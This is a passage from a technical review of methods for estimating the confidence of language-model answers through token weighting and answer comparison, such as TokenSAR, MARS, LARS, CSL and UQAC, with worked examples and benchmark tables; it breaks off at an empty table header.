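$$J = \sum_{y \text{ correct}} p(y \mid x)$$

Any spread of probability over several correct texts earns the same reward as putting it all on one, so their claim that every best solution does the latter is too strong. But the formula does push the probability of wrong texts towards zero, and it has no term that preserves an honest estimate of doubt. A model that has learned such sharp distributions can be confidently wrong on a new problem.

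Evaluation practices add to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing is always the better strategy. Commercial models can also show very sharp distributions. Toney-Wails and Wails asked GPT-4.1 to flip a coin in ten separate requests, half of which specified a fair coin. It answered "heads" every time, with an average probability of at least 0.999. There was no base version to compare it with, so the result does not isolate the effect of post-training, but it shows how far a token probability can be from the probability of the event it describes.

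Ma, Wen and colleagues propose training the model to state its confidence after its answer, with a separate reward for how accurate that confidence is. On mathematics, this reduced Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 while keeping the gains in answer accuracy. The improvement is in the stated confidence, so a system that reads token probabilities would still need its own correction.

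## Token weights from a separate model

In the example about Australia's capital, the wrong answer scored higher because an unusual opening word counted as much as the name of the city. Token weighting replaces these equal shares with a separate weight $w_t$ for each token:

$$C(x, y) = \exp\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \log p_t\right), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t = 1$$

Setting every weight to $1/T$ gives the length-normalised probability, as *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) points out. The weights add up to 1, so the score lies between the lowest and highest token probabilities. Giving a token more weight moves the score closer to that token's probability.

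Suppose the four tokens have weights of 0.05, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.80, so that the city name counts most. "The capital is Sydney" has token probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.40. The weighted sum of their logarithms is −0.744, and the score is 0.475. "Officially that is Canberra" has token probabilities of 0.10, 0.60, 0.95 and 0.90, which give a sum of −0.253 and a score of 0.776. This reverses the order under equal weights, where Sydney scored 0.76 and Canberra 0.48.

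Weighting can remove the part of the score that comes from wording, but it can't correct a confident mistake. If the model had given Sydney a probability of 0.95, the wrong answer would score 0.95 with these weights and rank higher again.

The hard part is finding suitable weights for any answer automatically. One approach is to run a second, smaller model over the finished text, so that the model that wrote the answer supplies only its token probabilities and, in one case, their entropies.

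### Deleting one token at a time

*Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced TokenSAR, which judges a token's importance by deleting it. In the paper's motivating example, a model is asked about the ratio of an object's mass to its volume and answers "density of an object". The answer is in the word "density", but "of" can contribute much of the measured uncertainty.

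To see how common this is, Duan and colleagues used the model OPT-13B to sample ten answers to each question in CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages of text. Most tokens had little effect on the meaning, and together these tokens accounted for most of the uncertainty. Their total is high partly because there are so many of them, as the researchers added up the uncertainty at each level of importance instead of averaging it.

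TokenSAR calculates its score in four steps:

1. Join the question and the answer, delete one answer token, and use a similarity model to compare the shortened text with the full one. The similarity $g_t$ runs from 0 to 1.
2. Subtract the similarity from 1 to get the token's relevance, $r_t = 1 - g_t$.
3. Repeat for every token and divide each relevance by the total, so that $w_t = r_t / \sum_j r_j$.
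4. Calculate the uncertainty, $-\sum_t w_t \log p_t$.

Suppose deleting each token of "The capital is Sydney" in turn gives similarities of 0.98, 0.96, 0.98 and 0.68. The relevances are 0.02, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.32, which add up to 0.40. Dividing by 0.40 gives the weights used above: 0.05, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.80. The TokenSAR value is 0.744, the negative logarithm of the score 0.475.

In real answers, models often split names into several tokens. *MARS* gives the example of a long answer to "What is the tallest building in the world?", which begins with "The Burj Khalifa in Dubai" and ends with praise for "modern engineering and architecture". The name is split into "Bur", "j", "K", "hal" and "ifa". Deleting any one of these tokens leaves most of the name in place, and TokenSAR gave each a weight of only 0.023 to 0.032, while "engineering" got 0.073. The six tokens of "The Burj Khalifa" together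 got 0.155, although they are the only part that answers the question.

The same example raises a second objection, that TokenSAR can't distinguish the answer from filler. Although both texts it compares include the question, a general similarity model measures how much the whole text has changed, not whether the shortened answer still answers the question. Deleting any single token from a long sentence changes little, so the weights end up nearly equal.

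### Comparing sampled answers

Duan and colleagues also proposed SentSAR, which applies the idea of relevance to whole answers. The system samples $K$ answers to a question and adds to each answer's probability the support it gets from the others:

$$E(y_i) = -\log\left(p(y_i \mid x) + \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{k \neq i} g(y_i, y_k)\, p(y_k \mid x)\right)$$

Here $g$ is the similarity between two answers and $\tau$ controls how much the support counts. SentSAR is the average of $E$ over the $K$ answers.

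Suppose the samples are "The capital is Canberra" (probability 0.46), "The capital is Sydney" (0.34) and "Officially that is Canberra" (0.05). The two Canberra answers have a similarity of 0.95, and each has a similarity of 0.30 to the Sydney answer. With $\tau = 1$, the value inside the logarithm for the "Officially" answer is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.46 + 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.59, so its unusual wording no longer makes it look doubtful. Duan and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.001, which multiplies the support from the other answers by 1,000 and makes an answer's own probability almost irrelevant. Raising $\tau$ to 1 changed the AUROC of the combined method described below by at most 0.002 in four tests.

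SentSAR resembles semantic entropy, but it measures how similar answers are instead of sorting them into groups. Duan and colleagues preferred this because they found about 36.7% of the grouping judgements unsatisfactory when they checked long answers by hand. But answers that contradict each other can still have high similarity. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) changed only the key fact in each of 1,000 correct answers. A general-purpose sentence encoder, different from the one Duan and colleagues used, still gave the original and changed answers an average similarity of 0.91. With a similarity that high, a Sydney answer would count as strong support for a Canberra answer.

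The full method, SAR, replaces the sequence probability in the SentSAR formula with the token-weighted score. Predictive entropy is the negative logarithm of the sequence probability, averaged over the sampled answers. Duan and colleagues report the following average AUROC values.

| Method | Instruction-tuned models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.675 | 0.643 |
| Length-normalised predictive entropy | 0.644 | 0.712 |
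| Semantic entropy | 0.653 | 0.731 |
| TokenSAR | 0.678 | 0.715 |
| SentSAR | 0.727 | 0.696 |
| SAR | 0.724 | 0.742 |

The two columns use different questions and different standards for a right answer, so scores can only be compared within a column. In each column, TokenSAR is just 0.003 above the better of the two versions of predictive entropy. Its lead of 0.034 over length-normalised predictive entropy in instruction-tuned models looks large only because length normalisation did badly there. Comparing sampled answers helped much more, putting SentSAR 0.052 above plain predictive entropy in one column and 0.053 in the other.

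For base models, SAR also does much better than SentSAR. But SAR's token weights add up to 1, so using them also normalises for length, which helped these models a great deal on its own. *Do Not Design, Learn* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2024) provides a cleaner comparison because it tests SentSAR with both length-normalised and TokenSAR scores. Averaged over five instruction-tuned models, the TokenSAR weights gave a small improvement, raising AUROC from 0.782 to 0.793 on TriviaQA and from 0.718 to 0.723 on Natural Questions.

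The marking method may also have affected the results. Duan and colleagues counted an answer as right if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with the reference, was above a threshold. A correct but wordy answer can therefore be marked wrong. Since sequence probability also falls with length, this marking method could have favoured plain predictive entropy in the instruction-tuned models, which tend to write longer answers.

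With Vicuna-13B, an instruction-tuned model, sampling five answers and computing their probabilities took 5.28 seconds per question, and comparing the answers for similarity added 2.58 seconds. SentSAR with only two samples took 2.64 seconds in total, and its average AUROC was still higher than that of predictive entropy with five samples: 0.708 versus 0.692 on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 0.685 versus 0.657 on TriviaQA.

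### Masking whole phrases

MARS (Meaning-Aware Response Scoring) removes whole phrases, such as "The Burj Khalifa", and tests whether the remaining text still answers the question. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025), a later comparison of such methods, describes MARS as emphasising tokens that answer the query and TokenSAR as emphasising tokens that carry meaning.

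The procedure divides the answer into phrases. For each phrase, it passes the question, the full answer and the answer without that phrase to BEM, an answer-equivalence model. BEM was designed to check whether a predicted answer matches a reference answer, and here the full answer serves as the reference. If BEM gives a probability $o$ that the shortened answer is still right, the phrase's importance is $1 - o$.

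MARS divides this importance equally among the tokens of the phrase and applies a softmax with a temperature of 0.01, so that the importances $u_t$ of all tokens add up to 1. Because the temperature is so low, a token whose value is 0.05 higher than another's before the softmax ends up with about 148 times its importance. In the Burj Khalifa example, the name received 0.84 of the total.

The final weight is the average of this importance and an equal share:

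$$w_t = \frac{1}{2L} + \frac{u_t}{2}$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens. Half of the total weight is therefore always spread evenly, which limits the damage if the importance model picks the wrong phrase but also lets some of the noise from wording back in. The MARS score equals the geometric mean of the length-normalised probability and the score that $u_t$ would give alone. The table shows the effect on the two answers about Australia.

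| Weights on the four tokens | Sydney (wrong) | Canberra (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal: 0.25 each | 0.761 | 0.476 |
| Importance only: 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.80 | 0.475 | 0.776 |
| MARS mixture of the two: 0.150, 0.175, 0.150, 0.525 | 0.601 | 0.608 |
| MARS mixture with all importance on the city: 0.125, 0.125, 0.125, 0.625 | 0.552 | 0.654 |

With importances of 0.05, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.80, the mixture almost produces a tie. The last row is closer to what MARS does in practice, because its softmax usually puts nearly all the importance on one short phrase. In "Tokyo is the capital city of Japan", for example, "Tokyo" received 0.994.

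Running BEM once per phrase would be slow, so MARS uses a single model with 110 million parameters, trained to imitate the whole procedure. This model finds the phrases and estimates their importance in one pass, whatever the length of the answer. TokenSAR needs one pass per token through a model with about 355 million parameters, so for a ten-token answer MARS needs about a thirtieth as much computation. When used with a 7-billion-parameter language model, the small model adds about 1.5% to computation and memory.

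*MARS* reports tests on five open models and three sets of factual questions. Replacing the length-normalised probability with the MARS score raised AUROC by 2.8 points on average, where a point is 0.01. The average gain was 4.9 points on TriviaQA, 2.4 on Natural Questions and 1.3 on WebQA. The importance model was trained on answers to training questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which may partly explain why WebQA gained least. Using MARS scores in semantic entropy raised AUROC by only 0.7 points on average. Semantic entropy already removes much of the noise from wording by pooling answers by meaning, so the weights have less to correct.

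Masking whole phrases instead of single tokens accounted for roughly half of MARS's improvement on TriviaQA. For Llama 2 7B, AUROC was 0.702 with equal weights, 0.725 when MARS masked single tokens and 0.751 when it masked phrases. How a phrase's importance is divided among its tokens also matters. Once a model has written "Shake", it is almost certain to continue with "speare", so the second token's probability is little evidence of whether Shakespeare is the right answer. Giving all of a phrase's importance to its least uncertain token lowered AUROC to 0.699, slightly worse than weighting all tokens in the answer equally. Giving it all to the most uncertain token worked about as well as dividing it equally within the phrase.

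The benefit almost disappeared on medical questions. Doctors helped the team select 415 questions that have a clear answer without multiple-choice options. AUROC for a medical version of Llama 2 7B rose only from 0.624 to 0.629, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few questions. The team suggests medical answers are harder to score because they often need several sentences of explanation.

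MARS also performed at about chance level when the relevant facts were not in a model's training text. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied it to OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.65 for facts in the training text, but between 0.48 and 0.53 for later events. The questions about later events were unusually hard because *LUMOS* kept only those that the models consistently failed to answer without options to choose from.

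### Training the scorer on right and wrong answers

TokenSAR and MARS both multiply weighted probabilities, which makes some problems difficult to solve. Yaldiz and colleagues, who include several members of the MARS team, give the example "The tallest building in the world might be Burj Khalifa". The words "might" and "Burj Khalifa" can both have high probabilities, but "might" expresses doubt about the name. A weighted product would treat the high probability of "might" as a sign of confidence.

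Low probability can also appear before the answer itself. Suppose a model writes "It is the coastal city of Sydney". The word "coastal" rules out Canberra, which is inland, so "Sydney" may have a probability of 0.97 even if "coastal" had only 0.40. Putting most of the weight on the city name would then hide the low probability of "coastal", the point at which the model could still have answered Canberra.

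The same probability can also correspond to different levels of accuracy for different kinds of answer. Yaldiz and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B was about equally accurate on questions about dates and people but gave higher probabilities to dates. A score based only on weighted probabilities would therefore be too high for dates.

Their alternative, LARS (Learnable Response Scoring), learns the whole scoring function from examples. It uses RoBERTa-base, a text model with about 125 million parameters. The input is the question followed by the answer, with a vector after each answer token to represent that token's probability. LARS divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins and assigns each bin its own block of positions in the vector. With 12 positions and four bins, for example, a probability in the second bin gives a vector with ones in positions 4 to 6 and zeros elsewhere. The model outputs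 a single number and is trained so that this number separates right answers from wrong ones.

The table gives AUROC values for single answers, averaged over the five instruction-tuned models that Yaldiz and colleagues tested. In the last column, LARS was trained on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

| Test questions | Equal weights | MARS | TokenSAR | LARS, same dataset | LARS, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
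| TriviaQA | 0.690 | 0.715 | 0.740 | 0.846 | – |
| Natural Questions | 0.660 | 0.668 | 0.684 | 0.788 | – |
| WebQA | 0.632 | 0.633 | 0.646 | – | 0.703 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.599 | 0.590 | 0.626 | 0.742 | 0.626 |

LARS has a large lead wherever it was trained on similar questions. It also transfers to WebQA, another set of short factual questions, but not to mathematics, where its advantage over TokenSAR disappears. Performance drops less when LARS is applied to a different language model from the one it was trained on. A scorer trained on answers from Llama 3 8B had an AUROC of 0.852 on answers from Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.858 for a scorer trained on Llama 2 7B's answers.

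TokenSAR beat MARS on all four datasets, despite its poor weights in the Burj Khalifa example. For Llama 2 13B on TriviaQA, MARS scored 0.641, below the 0.655 for equal weights. Weights that look sensible to a reader do not always produce a better ranking. In another test, which used Llama 3 8B and averaged scores over sampled answers, MARS raised AUROC from 0.747 to 0.801 on English questions but only from 0.692 to 0.695 on Turkish translations of them. The phrase and answer-equivalence models behind MARS are mainly designed for English.

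Part of LARS's advantage comes from the text of the question and answer rather than from token probabilities. For Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, a version given only the text scored 0.750, almost the same as MARS at 0.751, presumably because it had learned which kinds of questions and answers tend to involve errors. A version given only the probabilities scored 0.721, and one given both scored 0.851. The text and the probabilities therefore contain different information about errors, and a fixed weighting formula uses the text only to decide how much each probability counts.

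LARS must be trained on answers marked right or wrong. About 1,000 labelled questions were enough for it to beat the best of the other scoring functions on TriviaQA, and more labels improved it further. Yaldiz and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to compare the answers with references, so a team would need either reference answers or human markers. RoBERTa also limits the length of text LARS can process. LARS gives only a final number, whereas a weighted score also shows which tokens lowered it.

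Both *MARS* and Yaldiz and colleagues describe their scores as better calibrated, but their main results measure ranking. A team that needs probabilities would still have to check whether MARS or LARS scores are calibrated.

### Weights from embedding norms

Hoche and colleagues got token weights from an encoder originally built to tell whether two sampled answers state the same fact. An encoder turns a text into a vector, so a program can compare texts by comparing their vectors.

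To train it, they sampled ten answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 3,160 questions and had a second language model compare each answer with a reference. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one. Each training example contained two right answers, $a$ and $b$, and a wrong answer, $c$, to the same question. The training loss was

$$\max\left(0,\; \text{sim}(a, c) - \text{sim}(a, b) + 0.2\right)$$

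If the two right answers have a similarity of 0.9 and the wrong answer has a similarity of 0.8 to $a$, the loss is 0.1. The loss is zero when the wrong answer's similarity is at least 0.2 lower than the right answers'. Because all three answers address the same question and often share most of their words, the encoder has to rely on the words that state the fact.

The weights come from how the encoder combines tokens. It produces a vector for each token, averages these vectors and rescales the result to length 1. A token with a longer vector has more influence on the direction of the average, so Hoche and colleagues use the vector's length, or norm, as a measure of importance:

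$$w_t = \frac{\lVert h_t \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert h_j \rVert}$$

If the four tokens of "The capital is Sydney" have norms of 1, 2, 1 and 16, the weights are again 0.05, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.80. Hoche and colleagues apply them to the entropy at each position instead of the log-probability of the written token. With entropies of 0.33, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.67, the plain average is 0.33 and the weighted average is 0.58, because "Sydney" has both the highest entropy and the largest weight. The encoder and the language model may split words differently, so the method has to match up their tokens.

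Among 232 correct TriviaQA answers from Mistral 7B, the token with the highest weight was part of the reference answer in 72% of cases, compared with 3.9% for a randomly chosen token. The training data had no labels showing which words were important.

Hoche and colleagues tested the weights on 18 combinations of models and datasets, half of them with questions about images. None of these models or datasets had been used to train the encoder. Average AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.678, and the extra encoder pass took about a hundredth of a second per question. After they fitted a calibration correction for every method in the same way on separate data, average ECE fell from 0.161 to 0.143. As with SAR, comparing sampled answers brought a larger gain. Using the new encoder to group answers by meaning raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726.

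The token weights raised average AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.669 to 0.769 but lowered it on HotpotQA from 0.738 to 0.699, with a drop for all three language models. HotpotQA questions require a model to combine several facts. A model can get an intermediate fact wrong and still give the final name a high probability. Moving weight to the final name could then discard the evidence of the mistake, though Hoche and colleagues did not test this explanation.

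## Token weights from the model's own attention and from its reasoning

The scorers in the previous section all need a second model to work out which tokens matter. But the model that wrote the answer already computes attention weights in its many attention heads. Each head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far, according to how much it draws on each one. Different heads pick out different things, such as grammar, position or meaning, so the difficulty is finding the heads whose weights help predict whether an answer is right.

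### Attention while the model checks its answer

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024), in *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood*, get useful attention by making the model inspect its own answer. Their method, CSL, works as follows:

1. Put the question and the finished answer into a new prompt, which tells the model to focus on the answer and reply Y or N depending on whether it is correct. Four worked examples come first.
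2. Ignore the reply. Read how much attention the last token of the prompt gives to each answer token, $a_t$.
3. Divide by the total, so that $w_t = a_t / \sum_j a_j$.
4. Calculate the confidence, $\sum_t w_t \log p_t$, using the token probabilities from when the model wrote the answer.

If the last token gives 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.16 of its attention to the four tokens of "The capital is Sydney", and the other 0.80 to the rest of the prompt, the weights are again 0.05, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.80.

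The weights depend on the question as well as the answer. Lin, Trivedi and Sun paired one sentence about the first Moon landing with three questions, about when it happened, who was involved and what they did. Across the 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, attention to the date was higher when the question was about the date, and likewise for the people and the event.

To choose the heads, they calculate a separate confidence score with each head's weights and measure its AUROC on 1,000 questions with marked answers. They keep the ten best heads and average their weights. Weights from a single head also beat equal weights, but the result then depends more on chance. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the heads ranked in almost the same order on new questions from the same dataset.

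A variant called CSL-Next leaves out the checking prompt and reads the attention at the position just after the answer. CSL needs one extra pass through the model, but no extra text generation. The table gives AUROC averaged over Llama 2 13B, Gemma 7B and Mistral-7B.

| Test questions | Equal weights | TokenSAR | CSL-Next | CSL | CSL, heads chosen on CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.882 | 0.882 | 0.899 | 0.901 | 0.891 |
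| Natural Questions | 0.721 | 0.730 | 0.755 | 0.761 | 0.736 |
| CoQA | 0.717 | 0.720 | 0.730 | 0.728 | – |

The largest gain was for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, where AUROC was 0.711 with equal weights, 0.726 with TokenSAR and 0.767 with CSL. But CSL used 1,000 marked answers from the same dataset, while TokenSAR needs none. When the heads came from CoQA instead, CSL's AUROC fell to 0.727, about the same as TokenSAR's. This AUROC also varied a lot between random choices of the 1,000 questions, with a standard deviation of 0.033. On average, CSL with heads from CoQA kept less than half of its gain over equal weights on Natural Questions and about half on TriviaQA, while CSL-Next lost nearly all of its gain.

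The model's attention was more useful than its own judgement of its answer. On Natural Questions, p(True), which uses that judgement, had an AUROC of only 0.548 for Mistral-7B, close to chance. The p(True) prompt is worded differently, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that a model can attend to the right words and still judge its answer badly.

As with the weights in the previous section, the benefit shrinks when a method also compares sampled answers. Using CSL in place of the length-normalised probability in semantic entropy raised AUROC by about 0.011 on average. On CoQA, a score based only on the similarity between six answers reached 0.755 when the sampling was varied enough, compared with 0.728 for CSL, but it required six generations per question instead of one.

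Lin, Trivedi and Sun say they are mainly interested in ranking, not calibration. Their calibration plots look good only after they fitted a correction to the scores.

### Finding the risky edits in code

When a model fixes a program, most of its output is copied unchanged from the original, so nearly all the tokens have a probability close to 1. Whether the fix works depends on a few edits, and an average over the whole text therefore hardly differs between good and bad fixes. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, compared two such averages with three scores that concentrate on tokens the model is unsure of: the minimum token probability, the average of the $K$ lowest token probabilities, and attention-weighted uncertainty.

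Attention-weighted uncertainty assumes that a doubtful token matters more if later code depends on it. Each token's weight is 1 plus the total attention it receives from later tokens, and the method ranks tokens by

$$w_t (1 - p_t)$$

Suppose a function name has probability 0.70 and receives 1.5 in attention, while a formatting token has probability 0.60 and receives 0.2. Their values are 2.5 × 0.30 = 0.75 and 1.2 × 0.40 = 0.48, so the function name ranks higher despite its higher probability. The method keeps the top $K$ tokens, choosing $K$ for each text at the point where the ranked values level off. The confidence score is the unweighted average of these tokens' probabilities, so attention only affects which tokens are included.

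The study covered 14 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and three tasks: 777 bugs, 1,041 security flaws and 900 changes requested by human reviewers. Lin, Liu and colleagues applied Platt scaling to every score. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on the bugs, counting a fix as right only if it matches the reference exactly:

| Score after Platt scaling | ECE | Brier score | Confidence bins used, out of 10 |
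|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised probability | 0.11 | 0.21 | 3 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.03 | 0.21 | 2 |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.16 | 9 |
| Average of $K$ lowest | 0.06 | 0.18 | 7 |
| Attention-weighted uncertainty | 0.04 | 0.18 | 7 |

The arithmetic mean has the lowest ECE, but it gives almost every fix a similar confidence. The model fixed 32.9% of the bugs, so a constant confidence of 0.329 would have a Brier score of 0.22, nearly the same as the mean's 0.21. For five of the 14 models, all the scaled means fell into a single bin.

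Attention-weighted uncertainty avoids this problem, but attention contributes little to the improvement. On the bugs, the method had the same Brier score as the unweighted $K$ lowest for 11 of the 14 models, and the scores differed by 0.01 for the other three. The minimum, which uses no attention weights, had a lower Brier score than attention-weighted uncertainty for 12 models and the same score for two.

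On reviewers' requests, the whole-text averages ranked fixes better than the scores based on doubtful tokens did. Lin, Liu and colleagues suggest that a reviewer's comment often allows several good solutions, so a low token probability may only mean that the model had a choice. All the scores were poorly calibrated on this task. Fitting a separate Platt curve to each group of similar examples improved the minimum's calibration considerably. With CodeLlama 7B, for example, the minimum's ECE fell from 0.25 to 0.10 when any progress towards the reference counted as right, while that of attention-weighted uncertainty stayed at 0.26. The researchers reported the grouping settings that gave the best final results, so these gains may be somewhat optimistic.

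### Why the final answer looks certain after long reasoning

Token weighting for short answers assumes that the model's uncertainty shows up in the words that state the answer. When a model reasons first, the uncertainty may appear earlier. Suppose the question is how many eggs Ana has left if she buys 3 boxes of 12 and breaks 5. The model writes "3 × 12 = 38, and 38 − 5 = 33", giving "38" a probability of 0.55 and the correct "36" 0.45. Once it has written "38", the answer "33" follows by subtraction and has a probability of 0.99. A method that puts most of the weight on the final answer would report a confidence near 0.99.

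The model's overall probability of answering 33 is much lower. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, define it as a sum over every possible line of reasoning $r$:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid x) = \sum_r P(\text{answer} \mid r, x)\, P(r \mid x)$$

If "36" never leads to 33, the sum in the example is 0.55 × 0.99 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.54. With hundreds of reasoning tokens and thousands of candidates for each, the sum has too many terms to calculate exactly.

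Li, Qiang and colleagues found this effect to be strong when they tested nine models on GSM8K, using sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On such a set, assigning every answer a confidence of 1 gives an ECE of 0.50. The mean probability of the answer tokens had an ECE of 0.494, so almost every answer, right or wrong, had a score close to 1. Ma and colleagues found that averages over the full text are better calibrated, but these averages give the many routine words in the reasoning the same weight as the few steps that matter.

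### Scoring keywords in the reasoning

Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *CoT-UQ*, ask the model itself to find the important steps. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for step-by-step reasoning. The method has four stages:

1. Prompt the model to write numbered steps and a labelled final answer.
2. Ask it to extract keywords from each step. A step may have none.
3. Ask it to rate each keyword's importance to the final answer from 1 to 10, after showing it a few examples.
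4. Average the keywords' probabilities, weighted by importance.

If keyword $k$ has importance $t_k$ and probability $p_k$, the confidence is

$$c = \frac{\sum_k t_k\, p_k}{\sum_k t_k}$$

A keyword may contain several tokens, so $p_k$ is the mean or minimum of its tokens' probabilities. In the egg example, suppose the keywords are "3 × 12" with importance 4 and probability 0.98, "38" with importance 8 and probability 0.55, and "33" with importance 10 and probability 0.99. The confidence is (3.92 + 4.40 + 9.90) / 22 = 0.83. This is lower than 0.99 but still high, because the two high-probability keywords offset the low-probability one.

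Zhang and Zhang tested Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B on three sets of mathematics problems and two sets of questions that require combining facts. With the minimum as the basic score, the method raised average AUROC from 0.567 to 0.646 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.549 to 0.626 for Llama 2. The largest improvement was on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where Llama 2 went from 0.513 to 0.681. The embedding-norm weights in the previous section were weak on this kind of question.

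The reasoning can also help a model judge its answer. Zhang and Zhang added either the steps or the keywords to the p(True) prompt, using either all of them or only the most important ones. For Llama 3.1, this raised average AUROC from 0.526 to 0.573, which is still close to chance.

Zhang and Zhang describe their scores as better calibrated, but their main results measure ranking. The method also depends on the model noticing which steps matter, and the model must generate two additional pieces of text, the keywords and the ratings.

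### Following attention back from the answer

Li, Qiang and colleagues' own method, UQAC, finds the important reasoning tokens from attention, without asking the model to name them. It starts at the final answer and works backwards:

1. For each answer token, read the attention to all earlier tokens in every head. Reduce the weights of the ten most recent tokens, which tend to receive a lot of attention whatever they mean, and set the weight of the text's opening marker to zero for the same reason.
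2. Keep the 16 heads whose attention has the lowest entropy, meaning that it concentrates on few tokens. For each earlier token, take the highest weight from any of these heads.
3. Add up the weights over the answer tokens and select up to three reasoning tokens with the highest totals.
4. Repeat from the selected tokens until no new reasoning tokens appear. All the tokens selected along the way form the attention chain.
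5. Keep up to ten tokens from the chain, choosing those whose internal vectors are most similar to the answer's.

In the egg example, "33" might be traced back to "38" and "5", and "38" to "3" and "12". The simplest confidence score is the product of the probabilities of the answer and the tokens in its chain. If "38" has a probability of 0.55 and the other four tokens have 0.99 each, the score is 0.53. Unlike the weighted average in CoT-UQ, a product lets one low-probability token lower the whole score.

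Another version approximates the sum over lines of reasoning by replacing one chain token at a time with each alternative whose probability exceeds 0.01, then adding up the probabilities of reaching the same answer. Replacing "38" with "36" would add almost nothing to the sum, because the model would then rarely answer 33. The method needs about seven combinations on average, which the model can process in parallel.

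Unlike CSL, UQAC chooses its heads without labelled answers. The table gives the averages over the nine models, which have 1 to 9 billion parameters. MATH contains harder problems than GSM8K.

| Score | GSM8K AUROC | GSM8K ECE | MATH AUROC | MATH ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability, answer only | 0.609 | 0.494 | 0.742 | 0.481 |
| Mean probability, full text | 0.611 | 0.419 | 0.690 | 0.415 |
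| Sequence probability, full text | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.790 | 0.500 |
| UQAC, whole chain | 0.584 | 0.374 | 0.686 | 0.428 |
| UQAC, up to ten tokens | 0.607 | 0.280 | 0.680 | 0.216 |
| UQAC, with alternatives | 0.613 | 0.336 | 0.695 | 0.258 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.664 | 0.289 | 0.795 | 0.158 |

UQAC lowers ECE substantially but does not improve ranking. On MATH, the plain sequence probability ranks answers much better than UQAC does, although it is too close to zero for nearly every text to be useful as a stated confidence. Li, Qiang and colleagues explain that wrong solutions tend to be longer, which lowers their sequence probability.

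The length of the chain also strongly affects UQAC's calibration. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a long chain pushes the score towards zero, and limiting the chain to ten tokens halves the ECE on MATH. The attention itself matters less. In a test on three small models, Li, Qiang and colleagues skipped the backtracking and chose the tokens by similarity alone. Average ECE was almost unchanged on GSM8K, at 0.298 compared with 0.299, and rose from 0.225 to 0.250 on MATH. AUROC fell by 0.010 to 0.018 on the three datasets. These differences are small, although they conclude that the backtracking is crucial.

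### Replacing the selected probabilities with a constant

UQAC's score depends on two things, the probabilities of the selected tokens and how many tokens there are. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, separated them by keeping UQAC's selected tokens and changing their probabilities. In one version, every selected token received the mean token probability of its own solution. In the other, it received a single constant $c$, the average of those means over all of a model's solutions to a dataset. If UQAC selects $S$ tokens, the score is then

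$$C = c^S$$

With $c = 0.95$, a solution with 5 selected tokens scores 0.77 and one with 15 scores 0.46, whatever probabilities the model gave those tokens. Both replacements generally lowered ECE for the Qwen2.5 models tested, so the selected probabilities are probably not the reason for UQAC's good calibration. In a larger comparison of eight models on four sets of mathematics problems, using each solution's mean lowered ECE in 28 of 32 cases.

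The number of selected tokens may therefore be what helps predict correctness. The replacements may also have helped only by lowering overconfident scores overall. The larger comparison offers some evidence against this, because average AUROC rose from 0.616 to 0.667, and an overall shift in scores would not improve ranking. However, the version tested there also used each solution's mean probability, which ranks solutions better than UQAC does on its own.

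### Counting the tokens on which two models disagree

Li, Liu and colleagues then looked for a more informative count. In their method, divergent token confidence, a second model reads the finished solution and calculates its own next-token distribution at every position. The method measures the disagreement at each position with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the averaged distribution minus the average of the two separate entropies. Monte Carlo dropout uses the same calculation to compare runs of one model. In bits, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common. If one model gives "36" a probability of 0.9 and "38" a probability of 0.1, and the other gives the reverse, the divergence is 0.53. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, it is 0.28.

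A token is divergent if the value exceeds a threshold, which Li, Liu and colleagues set separately for each model family using 100 training problems. For Qwen2.5 the threshold is 0.50, so the first of these two cases counts and the second does not. The number of divergent tokens, $m$, gives the confidence directly:

$$C = \begin{cases} 0.95 - 0.09\,m & \text{if } m < 10 \\ 0.05 & \text{if } m \ge 10 \end{cases}$$

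A solution with four divergent tokens has a confidence of 0.59. A second version raises the mean token probability to the power $m + 4$, where $m$ is the number of divergent tokens. With a mean of 0.95 and $m = 4$, this gives 0.95⁸ = 0.66.

The main test used eight Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each paired with a small model from the same family. The problems came from MATH-500 (a subset of MATH) and three mathematics competitions (AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025). The table gives averages over all 32 combinations of model and problem set.

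| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
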